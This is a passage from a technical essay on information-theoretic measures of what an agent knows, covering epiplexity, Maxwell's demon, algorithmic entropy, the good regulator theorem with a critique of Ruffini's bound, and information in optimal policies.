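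|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P\* and measures the structure that this observer can find. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for P\* and measures what still looks random to the observer.

Adding a time limit to sophistication would not work. The halting condition excluded a short program that runs whatever it receives as data. With a time limit, that program could meet the condition by stopping when time runs out, and every string would again have almost no sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this because P has to be chosen for the whole random variable, before anyone knows which string will come up.

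This also gives a sensible result for ciphers. Suppose a generator stretches a random 256-bit key to a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, and K^t is at most that plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant, so the output looks random and unstructured to an observer without the key.

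If one-way functions exist, some random variables provably have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. This bound guarantees very little structure, and the evidence that real data have much more comes from experiments.

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. Counting the bits needed to store a network's weights would overstate how much it has learned, so they estimate the information it takes in during training. In the simpler of their two methods, they record the network's loss on each new piece of data before training on it, then add up how far each loss exceeds the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token (a small piece of data, such as a character) over a million tokens and then stays level, the estimate is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. Random data give an estimate near zero, because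 the loss never falls. Very simple data also give a low estimate, because the loss falls almost at once.

This method isn't rigorous, partly because it relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on data that a "teacher" network generates. Each step adds roughly the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's output using the student's predictions. The total is the length of an actual description of the student, with a known running time. The rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

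One set of experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, under three rules that take equally few bits to specify:

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
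| 54 | Complex moving patterns | Medium | High |

In another experiment, networks received a row of 32 cells with up to five hidden, and had to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the epiplexity also rose. The networks had to learn to infer the hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never did. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, where the reader has to deduce a culprit the author may simply have chosen.

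More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. The researchers trained networks to predict rule 54 over 64 steps. At smaller computing budgets, networks that predicted the final row directly did best, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they learned more of the moving patterns and how these collide. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out 16 successive stages of the calculation did better. Epiplexity dropped abruptly at that point, most likely because these networks needed to learn only the rule.

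The researchers also trained networks on 5 billion tokens of chess games, with either the moves or the final position written first. Putting the position first makes prediction harder, because the network must work out how the game could have reached it. This order produced higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks that had learned from position-first games matched the others on difficult chess puzzles and were considerably better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

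For natural data, the researchers compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, using 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. When the researchers extrapolated to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, language again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest.

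Epiplexity describes data, whereas Flint asks about an agent. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, in which the model receives a fixed string as additional input. An investigator could use the agent's memory as that string and measure how much it shortens the two-part description of the data. Suppose the data are the best moves in a million chess positions. Without a time limit, a rulebook is as useful as AlphaZero's network, because a short program could use the rules to follow every possible game to its end. With a limit of one second per move, the network helps far more. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology would score higher than its videos of people if extracting the model from the videos took longer than the limit.

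*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) applies the term to agents more directly. It defines an agent's epiplexity as the mutual information between the agent's internal state and a variable that describes the hidden structure of its environment. The benchmark used to test the agent supplies this variable, but the owner of the vacuum cleaner has no such variable for the house.

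### Whose time limit?

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that information in their sense depends on the observer, since the same object can look random to one observer and structured to another with different computing power. The agent can be that observer, so this need not bring an outsider back into the definition. The speed of a vacuum cleaner's processor is a physical fact that an investigator can measure without any beliefs about houses. That speed is also relevant to Flint, who wants to know what a machine can act on.

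The time limit depends on both the machine's speed and a deadline, which someone must choose. A vacuum cleaner that performs a billion operations a second has 100 million steps if it must avoid a chair within a tenth of a second, but nearly 30 trillion if it can plan overnight. The increase is about 18 doublings, which would add some 90,000 bits to the score of the robot with the hashes. If the machine can also send its data to a data centre, the investigator must decide whether those computers count as part of the agent.

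Setting the time limit by each agent's own speed can also produce odd comparisons. Suppose two robots store the same billion digits of π, and only the faster one could calculate them within its time limit. The slower robot scores up to 3.3 billion bits, and the faster one scores almost nothing, although it can do everything the slower one can. This happens because the score measures how much the memory adds to what the processor could do without it. To compare the robots fairly, an investigator would have to give both the same time limit, which couldn't be based on either robot's speed alone.

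The class of allowed programs is harder to derive from the agent. K^t(w|a) allows any short, fast program, including one that contains a key the agent has never had. An investigator could allow only programs that the agent can already run or find for itself. Ebtekar and colleagues describe something similar for an AI program running inside a computer, where what is accessible to the AI depends on its own code and on the computer's command line, storage and network connections. But an agent scores zero if its memory is part of the background, so the investigator would have to include the agent's code in the background and leave out its memory, while in a neural network the same weights serve as both code and memory.

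The agent's limits also can't determine the probabilities that V-information and epiplexity need. Time-bounded complexity needs no probabilities and applies to a single memory and a single world, but an encrypted record counts as readable under this measure even when nobody has the key.

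## What can an agent physically do with this information?

Time limits and families of predictors restrict what an agent could read from its memory, but someone has to choose them. A physical test of how much disorder the agent can remove from another system depends less on anyone's choices. This test provides the strongest argument that algorithmic mutual information is an objective property of an agent and its world, because two observers with different beliefs about a box of gas will still agree on whether the gas has ended up in one corner.

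### Maxwell's demon

In his 1871 textbook *Theory of Heat*, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that can see individual molecules and guards a small door between two halves of a box of gas. If this "demon" lets molecules pass only from left to right, the gas collects on the right. The demon seems to have reduced the entropy of the gas without increasing entropy anywhere else, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

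Leo Szilard reduced the gas to a single molecule in 1929. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, notes which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition to the far end. This turns heat from the surroundings into k_B T ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Szilard saw that using a one-bit record had to produce compensating entropy, but didn't clearly identify which step produced it. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that resetting a one-bit memory releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. Charles Bennett then argued that a demon can in principle measure without releasing heat, but must release it when it clears its memory for the next round.

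The demon can reduce that cost by compressing its records before it erases them. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, therefore measured the cost by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the records. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) disputes Bennett's account and attributes the cost to measurement. An unavoidable cost of measurement would make the limit derived below harder to reach, but wouldn't raise it.

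### Moving disorder into a memory

Ebtekar and Hutter count the demon's memory as part of the physical system throughout, so they don't need to wait for the demon to complete a cycle. Let x be the state of the gas, written as a string, and write 0 for a blank memory. In the simplest case, the demon acts in two steps:

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0)

It copies the state of the gas into its memory, then uses the copy to put the gas into a standard state. Both steps are reversible, because the result of each step determines what came before. A reversible rule with a short description can't change the complexity of a state by more than a constant, since a program for either state, together with the rule, gives a program for the other. Therefore, up to a constant,

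K(0,x) = K(x,x) = K(x,0) = K(x)

The gas has lost K(x) bits of disorder and the memory has gained them.

The demon can erase a copy of x only while another copy remains. Clearing its memory too would take (x, 0) to (0, 0). A single rule that did this for every x would turn many states into one, which reversible laws of motion don't allow. A rule made for one particular x could be reversible, but it would have to contain x, so it wouldn't be short.

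Most demons measure only part of the state. Let m(x) be the result of the measurement and y the state in which the demon leaves the gas:

(0, x) → (m(x), x) → (m(x), y)

If the total complexity doesn't fall during the second step, then, up to a constant,

K(m(x), x) ≤ K(m(x), y)

By the chain rule, we can subtract K(m(x)) from both sides, which leaves the complexity of each gas state given the shortest program for the measurement:

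K(x) − I(m(x):x) ≤ K(y) − I(m(x):y)

Mutual information can't fall below zero by more than a constant, so

K(x) − K(y) ≤ I(m(x):x) + O(1)

The demon can reduce the gas's disorder by at most the amount of information it has about the gas. It reaches this limit if the second step is reversible and leaves no mutual information between the memory and the gas.

Suppose the gas has 1,000 particles, each in the left or right half of the box at random, and the demon records the positions of 400 of them. If it then moves those 400 to the left, the complexity of the gas falls from about 1,000 bits to 600, a drop equal to the 400 bits it recorded. The record doesn't need to be true in the ordinary sense. If the demon had stored "left" for every particle on the right and vice versa, a slightly different rule would tidy the gas equally well, so the flipped map that seemed to deserve a lower score than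 a correct one is just as useful to the demon.

### What the derivation assumes

The step that compares total complexities relies on an algorithmic version of the second law, which Ebtekar and Hutter derive from Levin's conservation law. It needs a Markovian coarse-graining, in which the present cell contains everything in the past that matters for the future. If the cells are equally large and no heat enters or leaves, the law says that, with probability greater than 1 − δ,

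K(earlier state) − K(later state) ≤ K(t) + log₂(1/δ) + O(1)

where t is the time between the two states. The term K(t) is necessary because even a simple mechanism may return to a tidy state after a very long cycle, and someone could pick exactly that moment to look. Specifying the moment takes bits. If we count time in the smallest units physicists use, any duration up to the age of the universe takes fewer than 219 bits. The other term allows for luck. A chance of failure of 2^−1000 adds 1,000 bits, which is negligible for a gram of gas but more than many small agents know.

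The laws of motion, including whatever steers the gas, must also have a short description on the reference machine. A complicated controller could contain a copy of x, and if we left it out of the calculation, the gas would appear to break the law. For the same reason, the calculation must include the demon's memory.

These assumptions don't include a prior over the state of the gas. The probability in the theorem comes from the hidden details inside the cells, and the result holds regardless of how the gas reached its initial state. This improves on the usual treatment, which requires a probability for each state.

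### Three ways to tidy up

Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar on these ideas, uses the same accounting to describe optimisation, meaning any process that steers part of the world towards a narrow set of states, such as a builder turning scattered bricks into a house. Total disorder can't fall, but Daniel C distinguishes three ways an agent can reduce the disorder of a subsystem. The table shows how each could remove 1,000 bits.

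| Method | Agent's memory | Subsystem | Surroundings | Mutual information of agent and subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release heat | No change | −1,000 | At least +1,000 | No change |
| Absorb the disorder into memory | +1,000 | −1,000 | No change | No change |
| Spend existing information | No change | −1,000 | No change | −1,000 |

The demon that starts with a blank memory uses the second method. Its work has two steps, copying and tidying, and the tidying alone is an example of the third method. An agent that already has a record of the subsystem can tidy the subsystem without filling any more memory or releasing any heat. The agent still has the record afterwards, but can't use it again because it no longer describes the subsystem.

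Compression helps with all three methods. If the disorder has a pattern, the agent can store it in fewer bits, or compress it before releasing it as heat. The agent must compress it early, because the pattern disappears once the heat has spread through the surroundings.

### Can an onlooker's beliefs change what a demon can do?

Daniel C argues that a demon's capacity to reduce a gas's disorder can't depend on what anyone else believes. Suppose the demon has a memory of 10,000 bits, of which 6,000 hold incompressible records and 4,000 are blank, so it can absorb 4,000 more bits of disorder. If an onlooker becomes more confident about what the records contain, the demon gains no blank space. But the usual entropy of the memory depends on a probability distribution. If that distribution is the onlooker's, the entropy falls as the onlooker's confidence grows, and the calculation gives the demon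 more capacity.

Daniel C also explains why this seems to work. An onlooker who learns the 6,000 bits must store them somewhere, such as a brain or a notebook. That store now has 6,000 bits of mutual information with the demon's memory, so the onlooker can use it to clear the memory. The extra capacity comes from this second physical record, and the demon on its own still has only 4,000 blank bits.

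The two accounts differ when an onlooker is confident but wrong. An onlooker who becomes certain of the wrong 6,000 bits also assigns the memory an entropy of zero. But if the wrong bits are random, using them to clear the memory just replaces one random string with another. The mutual information was zero throughout, which correctly predicts that the attempt will fail.

In another example from Ebtekar and Hutter, a robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The robot will then do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the complexity of the actual state shows which. Averaging over both outcomes instead suggests that it can do about half a charge's worth.

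This is a strong reason not to use an onlooker's prior to describe what the demon can do. It gives weaker support for a single exact limit on the demon's work, because the calculated limit still depends on the reference machine, even though the work itself doesn't.

### The price of a gigabyte

One bit of mutual information is worth at most k_B T ln 2 of work. At 300 kelvins, which is about room temperature, this is

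1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so an agent can extract about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of work from a gigabyte of perfect knowledge. That would run a one-watt lamp for 23 trillionths of a second, or lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about two thousandths of a millimetre. Even this gain is temporary, because the gigabyte of used records remains in memory, and if it can't be compressed, erasing it takes at least as much energy as the agent gained.

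The agent also has to act quickly. Ebtekar and Hutter show that any mutual information two systems lose while they aren't interacting counts as newly produced entropy. Each molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so a record of the molecules' positions would be almost useless long before a person could act on it.

Information can be worth far more in practice. Suppose a 20-bit code opens a locker containing a battery that holds 10,000 joules. By the calculation above, the code is worth about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, because the battery's energy was available to anyone who could reach it and the code only provides access. Similarly, a million-bit model of human psychology in a robot vacuum cleaner would be worth 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, the same as a million bits about the dust in its bag, so the owner can't use this figure to tell whether the machine is dangerous.

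An agent can also produce a great deal of order while knowing almost nothing. A freezer that turns a gram of water into ice reduces its entropy by about 1.3 × 10²³ bits, without any record of where the molecules were. It does this by releasing heat. If the demon can release an amount of heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, the limit becomes

K(x) − K(y) ≤ I(m(x):x) + Q/(k_B T ln 2) + O(1)

For everyday machines, the heat term is so large that the information term hardly matters. Mutual information is therefore a tight limit only for a system with no energy supply and nowhere to release heat, and few agents are that isolated.

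The constant is also awkwardly large. The 12 GiB interpreters that Ebtekar and Hutter imagined correspond to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, 13 times the value of the gigabyte.

### Engines that miss the pattern

The inequality limits what any process could do with the two states. A particular demon may do much worse because it doesn't have the right program. If a gas were arranged according to the output of a pseudorandom generator, a demon without the key would fill its memory with a record it couldn't compress, even though a short program describes the gas completely.

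Zurek describes how a demon could replace a long record with a shorter program that generates it. The demon runs the program to make a second copy of the record, uses it to cancel the original, and then runs the program backwards until only the program is left. In principle, none of this requires work, but the demon must already have the program. Zurek assumes it does to find the highest possible efficiency, and accepts that a real demon will usually fail to find the shortest description.

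Ebtekar and Hutter's "information engine" has the same weakness. It takes in strings from its surroundings, compresses them with a fixed algorithm, and uses the blank space this creates for tasks such as repairing damage or copying a genome. K(x) limits how well any algorithm could compress a string x. If the engine's algorithm doesn't capture the pattern in x, its output may be longer than x and use up some of the blank space. The engine can eventually run out of blank space, which Ebtekar and Hutter describe as having "starved to death".

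How large can the gap be? Merhav (2026), in *Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite–State Information Engines*, answers this for simple engines that run along a tape of symbols. These engines have fixed energy levels and finitely many internal states, and they process the tape in segments of a fixed length. On a tape of 0s and 1s, the most work they can extract per symbol is

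k_B T ln 2 × (1 − h)

where h is the number of bits per symbol that remain after the best compression based on how often different blocks occur. Resetting the tape costs at least k_B T ln 2 × h per symbol, so the two amounts always add up to k_B T ln 2.

A very short program can fill a tape with the binary numbers in order: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. An ideal demon could therefore extract nearly k_B T ln 2 of work per symbol from the tape. But in the long run, all blocks of a given length are equally common on it, so h is 1. By Merhav's theorem, no engine of this kind can get any work per symbol from the tape in the long run, even if its designer knew the whole sequence. Resetting the tape takes as much work as resetting a tape of coin tosses.

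Merhav also calculated how much work particular engines can extract from the Thue–Morse sequence. The sequence starts with 0, and each step appends a copy with every bit flipped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001. An ideal demon could again extract almost k_B T ln 2, or about 0.693 k_B T, per symbol. An engine that exploits only the frequencies of pairs can extract at most 0.347 k_B T. Merhav's general-purpose engine extracts 0.107 k_B T with segments of 16 symbols and 0.307 k_B T with segments of 256.

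An engine can't do well on everything. Suppose an engine without memory processes segments of n bits, and let L(b) be n minus the average work it extracts from segment b, measured in units of k_B T ln 2. Merhav proves that

Σ 2^(−L(b)) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all possible segments. For example, an engine that extracts 990 units from a 1,000-bit segment can do so for at most 1,024 of the 2^1000 possible segments. The numbers 2^(−L(b)) behave like probabilities, and in the other direction, Merhav builds engines by turning a chosen set of probabilities into energy levels.

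So we need a prior again to work out what a particular engine can do, but this prior is a property of the engine itself. The owner doesn't have to supply it and could, in principle, calculate it from the engine's energy levels. This is closer to what Flint wanted than a prior that reflects an onlooker's opinion. How much the engine can do therefore depends on its design as well as its mutual information with the tape.

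### What the demon doesn't yet know

Zurek's own measure, which Gács later revised, describes the demon's situation from the inside. If d is the data that the demon has collected so far, the physical entropy of the system is

H_d + K(d)

Zurek shows that the net work a demon can get from a process, after subtracting the work needed to update its memory, is at most k_B T ln 2 times the increase in H_d + K(d). Here H_d is the Shannon entropy of the states consistent with the data d, and K(d) is the complexity of the data.

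Suppose a demon thinks that all arrangements of 1,000 particles between the two halves of a box are equally likely. Before it looks, H_d is 1,000 bits and K(d) is close to zero. If it finds a random arrangement, H_d falls to zero while K(d) rises to about 1,000 bits, so the sum stays about the same and the demon can extract no net work. If it finds that the particles alternate between left and right, K(d) stays small and the sum falls by almost 1,000 bits. The demon can then extract nearly 1,000 k_B T ln 2 of work, even after clearing its memory.

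For Ebtekar and Hutter, the alternating gas had low entropy before anyone looked, and the demon's measurement revealed an opportunity that already existed. In Zurek's account, the entropy falls when the demon looks, because H_d depends on what the demon thought possible. Zurek accepts complexity alone as a satisfactory measure for an outside observer who describes the demon and the gas together, but argues that a demon inside needs both complexity and H_d.

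Zurek's *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice* considers whether a demon could gain net work by acting only when it gets lucky. The demon looks for a single molecule in a small compartment of a box and reversibly undoes every measurement that fails to find it there. If the compartment takes up 1/1,024 of the box, a success provides 10 k_B T ln 2 of work, which averages about 0.0098 k_B T ln 2 per attempt. But the demon has to record whether each attempt succeeded in order to decide what to do next. Even after compression, this record takes about 0.0112 bits per attempt, so erasing it takes more work than the demon gained.

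Ebtekar and Hutter can replace H_d with K(x|m(x)\*), the complexity of the gas given the shortest program for the measurement. This removes the prior from the limit on what the demon can do. But the demon can't use K(x|m(x)\*) to decide whether another measurement is worthwhile, because it depends on details of x that the demon hasn't measured. To decide, the demon needs some expectation about what it will find, which the probabilities in H_d provide in Zurek's formula.

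## Does successful control prove that an agent knows its world?

A demon that releases no heat can tidy a gas only as far as its information about the gas allows. Similarly, if a robot vacuum cleaner reliably keeps a house in order, perhaps it must contain information about the house, and its owner could infer this without reading its memory. But this inference needs a different argument, because the demon's limit hardly constrains a vacuum cleaner, which has a power supply and can release heat.

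### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the Shannon entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulators that achieve this always give the same response to the same state. The response is therefore a function of the state, and they called the regulator a model in this sense.

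Suppose a regulator always brings a room to 20 degrees by turning on a heater when the room is cold, turning on a fan when it is hot, and doing nothing when it is mild. If opening a window would cool a hot room just as well, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the fan and the window is equally good. But the room's state no longer determines the regulator's response, and Conant and Ashby exclude such a regulator as "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repeat the usual complaint that the theorem therefore covers only some good regulators. The word "model" also overstates the result. If one response works in every state, a regulator that always gives that response satisfies the theorem, although nobody could learn anything about the room from it.

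In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a stricter result from control engineering, the internal model principle. If a controller must cancel a whole class of disturbances exactly, even when the controlled system changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the mechanism that generates them. For example, it needs an oscillator to cancel a hum at the oscillator's frequency, and an integrator, which adds up past errors, to hold a temperature exactly constant. The principle is most precise for linear systems whose laws don't change over time.

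Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute a model to every good regulator. The observer first chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, such as all those with the room between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of these combinations is closed, meaning that the agent and environment never leave it once inside. The observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. The belief stays true as the agent's state changes, because the combination never leaves the set.

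This is close to Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition of the information in a register, but uses the closed set instead of the designer's list of possible states. It has the same weakness, since the beliefs depend on which set the observer picks. The beliefs can also be trivial. If a cellar stays between 19 and 25 degrees whatever its thermostat does, the thermostat may "believe" only that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues accept that beliefs can be trivial, and use this to explain how some artificial creatures manage their tasks with no apparent model.

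### Switching the regulator off

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) looks for a measurable amount of information shared between a single machine and a single world. The journal version (2026) keeps the main theorem and the conclusion drawn from it.

The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange symbols for N steps, with N available to every program as an extra input. The world also produces an output string x, such as a record of how far a room is from its target temperature. Ruffini says that R contains a model of W if I(W:R) is greater than zero, up to a logarithmic error. This means that knowing R makes the world's program shorter to describe, even if R doesn't simulate the world.

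To isolate the regulator's contribution, we run the same world again with a silent regulator that sends only zeros. The gap is

Δ = K(output with the silent regulator) − K(output with R)

and R is a good algorithmic regulator if Δ is positive. For example, if a day's temperature record takes 5,000 bits to describe with the heating off and 1,000 bits with the thermostat on, the gap is 4,000 bits.

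Ruffini's main theorem is

P((W,R)|x) ≤ C · 2^(I(W:R)) · 2^(−Δ)

where the left side is the probability of one particular pair after someone has seen x, and C is a constant. The proof has three steps:

1. By the coding theorem, the programs that print x have a total weight of about 2^(−K(x)) under the universal prior. One of them describes the pair in K(W,R) bits, runs the two together and prints x. The pair's share of the total is therefore about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
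2. By the definition of mutual information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R).
3. A short program can run W with the silent regulator and print the result, so W is at least as complex as that result, up to a constant. This means that K(x) − K(W) is at most −Δ, again up to a constant.

Together these steps give the bound C · 2^(I(W:R) − Δ − K(R)). K(R) can't be negative, so Ruffini drops it to get the simpler formula.

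Ruffini then moves from single pairs to all pairs at once, and concludes that I(W:R) is at most Δ − k with probability no more than a constant times 2^(−k). If this were right, a gap of 4,000 bits would make it almost certain that the thermostat and its world share nearly 4,000 bits.

### A thermostat is too small

Ruffini's example is a home thermostat, whose world includes the room, the heater, the weather, the people in the house and the schedule of target temperatures. A simple on/off thermostat lets the temperature drift within a narrow band. It has no integrator, so by the internal model principle it can't hold a constant temperature exactly. Ruffini still counts it as a good algorithmic regulator because it makes the temperature record simpler. Its rule reflects the facts that heating warms the room, that the room responds slowly, and that the weather and the target usually change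 slowly too.

The thermostat plausibly shares some information with its world, but the amount must be small, because I(W:R) can't be much larger than K(R), and a rule such as "start heating below 19 degrees and stop above 21" takes perhaps a few hundred bits. Suppose we record the temperature every minute for a year, and each reading takes 5 bits to describe without the thermostat and 1 bit with it. Over 525,600 readings, the gap is about 2.1 million bits. Ruffini's conclusion then implies that the thermostat almost certainly shares about 2.1 million bits with its world, thousands of times more than its program could hold. After ten years the gap is ten times larger, although the rule hasn't changed.

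The thermostat does this by measuring the temperature as it runs. It uses each reading to decide whether to heat and then discards it, so its program doesn't need to contain any of this information at the start. A gap can therefore build up without the regulator storing a matching amount of knowledge.

### Two to the power of a thousand unlikely worlds

The bound on single pairs is correct, so the mistake must be in extending it to all pairs. Pairs that share little information may each be improbable and still have a large total probability if there are enough of them, just as it can be likely that some ticket wins a large lottery even though each ticket is very unlikely to win.

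An appendix to the preprint describes a near-counterexample, a world that prints zeros if the regulator's message begins with a long run of zeros and otherwise prints a stored random string. A regulator can get the simple output while sharing almost no information with this world. But the silent regulator also sends zeros, so it gets the same output and the gap is zero.

If we swap the two responses, the gap becomes large. Let W contain a random string z of b bits. W reads the regulator's whole message, then prints z if the message was all zeros, or b zeros if it included a 1. A regulator that sends a single 1 takes only a few bits to describe, so I(W:R) is close to zero, but the gap is close to b.

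Suppose b is 1,000. Each such pair has a probability of about 2^(−1000), reduced by a fixed factor for the instructions that every pair needs. There are about 2^1000 choices of z, each giving a different world, so the powers of two cancel in the total and only the fixed factor remains. If the instructions take 60 bits, these pairs have a total probability of at least roughly 2^(−60), whether z has a thousand bits or a million. Ruffini's conclusion would require the total to be around 2^(−1000) in the first case and 2^(−1,000,000) in the second. No constant can account for the difference, because b can be as large as we like. Taking the size of the gap as given doesn't help either, since nearly all of these pairs have a gap of that size.

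The appendix makes the same mistake in a more general argument. It claims that programs k bits longer than the shortest one for x have a total probability of order 2^(−k), but that is about the probability of each one. There can be about 2^k of them, so together they can have a substantial share of the probability.

The limit on Maxwell's demon still holds here, because the string z is still inside the world and only the printed record has become simpler. A cork has much the same effect on a bottle of wine. Without the cork, the wine may spill in a complicated pattern, but the cork doesn't need to know anything about wine to keep it in place. Ruffini suggests that investigators could find agents by trying out different boundaries and choosing the subsystems with the largest gaps, but this method might select many objects that, like corks, have a large effect without needing to know anything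 about what they control.

Restoring the term K(R) makes it clearer why the gap is weak evidence of shared information. By the chain rule, K(R) − I(W:R) equals K(R|W\*), up to a constant, where W\* is the shortest program for the world. The full bound is then

P((W,R)|x) ≤ C · 2^(−Δ − K(R|W\*))

Information that the regulator shares with the world offsets only the bits needed to describe that information in the regulator, so it can't offset the gap. The table compares three kinds of pair, each with a gap of 1,000 bits, leaving out fixed instructions.

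| World | Regulator's message | K(R) | I(W:R) | Probability of one pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 changes the output from z to zeros | A single 1 | 0 | 0 | 2^(−1000) | 2^1000 |
| Prints z XOR the message | z | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2^(−1000) | 2^1000 |
| Any 1 changes the output from z to zeros | 1,000 unrelated random bits | 1,000 | 0 | 2^(−2000) | 2^2000 |

In each row, the number of pairs cancels the small probability of a single pair. The most probable kind overall depends on the lengths of the fixed instructions, and therefore partly on the reference machine, but not on the size of the gap.

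### When success is evidence

The theorem still lets us compare particular explanations. If two world-regulator pairs would both produce x, and have equally complex worlds and equally complex regulators, each extra bit of information shared between world and regulator doubles a pair's relative probability. This conclusion relies on the universal prior over programs, so Ruffini's term "distribution-free" is accurate only in the sense that nobody has to supply a distribution for the particular world.

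An investigator who knows how the world uses the regulator's message can say more. In the second row of the table, anyone who has the world and its output can work out the message. Ruffini's appendix shows that if the whole regulator can be recovered in this way, then, up to a logarithmic error,

I(W:R) ≥ K(R) − K(x)

A 1,000-bit regulator that turns the output into zeros must therefore share about 1,000 bits with such a world. This argument uses no probabilities and applies to a single pair of regulator and world. Chance is also a poor explanation for success in these worlds. If coin tosses determine the message, the probability of simplifying a random output by Δ bits is at most 2^(1−Δ), which is about one in 500,000 when Δ is 20.

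Sending the right 1,000-bit password is good evidence of shared information, but keeping a bottle closed is not, even though Δ is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the investigator has to examine how the world works or try other messages.

According to the appendix, comparing one run with the regulator on and one with it off can't strictly prove that I(W:R) is positive. The regulator and the report of its success may together reveal something about the world that the regulator alone doesn't, just as a scrambled string and its key together reveal a message. Ruffini tried to avoid this problem by using probabilities, but the argument for all pairs fails.

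Ruffini also describes a good regulator as behaving as if it were trying to make the output simple. By the coding theorem, the universal prior of the regulated output is about 2^Δ times that of the unregulated one, so a larger gap Δ always means a higher score. Ruffini presents this as a way of representing behaviour, without claiming anything about what happens inside the regulator, and it applies to corks as well. If x is the thermometer's record, a thermostat that jammed the thermometer at 20 degrees would score higher than a working one.

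### What an optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gets an exact figure by assuming much more about the agent and its world. The environment has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. The environment consists of a list of probabilities, one for each possible result of each action in each state. The agent always sees the current state, has no memory, and follows a fixed policy that gives one action per state. Its rewards depend only on the state, and at least two states have different rewards.

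Suppose an observer knows the rewards but knows nothing about the environment, and represents this ignorance by a uniform prior over all possible lists of probabilities. Someone then shows the observer the policy that earns the most reward. Harwood and colleagues prove that the Shannon mutual information between the environment and this policy is exactly

n log₂ m bits

For a robot with 10 rooms and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. The figure is the same whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward, or a sum in which later rewards count for less. The only exception is when the period is one step and the agent can start in only some of the states, because the policy's choices in the other states then never matter.

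The proof shows that each of the m^n possible policies is best in an equal share of the space of environments. Ties don't affect the shares, because expected reward varies so smoothly with the environment's probabilities that two different policies can do equally well only in a set of environments with zero volume. If two policies differ only in room 3, where one chooses action A and the other chooses action B, then swapping the effects of A and B in that room turns every environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is best. The swap doesn't change any volumes, so the two policies have equal shares. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the environment down to a fraction 1/m^n of the original space, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

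Since only m^n policies exist, this is the most information that any policy could provide on average. It is still far less than a full description of the environment would contain. The robot's 10 rooms and 4 actions involve 360 independent probabilities. Recording each to 10 bits would take 3,600 bits, but the optimal policy provides only 20. Harwood and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier theorem, which shows that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, an investigator can reconstruct an approximate model of the whole environment from its policy. An agent with a single goal needs to reveal only which action is best in each state.

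The figure depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled, but many realistic priors don't. If the owner already knows that action A is best in every room, they gain no information from seeing the robot choose A. Likewise, the second investigator of the shipping container got zero because they had assumed that the object was always in box 5.

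The information also doesn't have to help the agent. If we replace every reward r with 1 − r, the worst policy becomes the best one, so the worst policy also provides n log₂ m bits. Like the map with every bit flipped, it depends on the world as closely as the best policy does.

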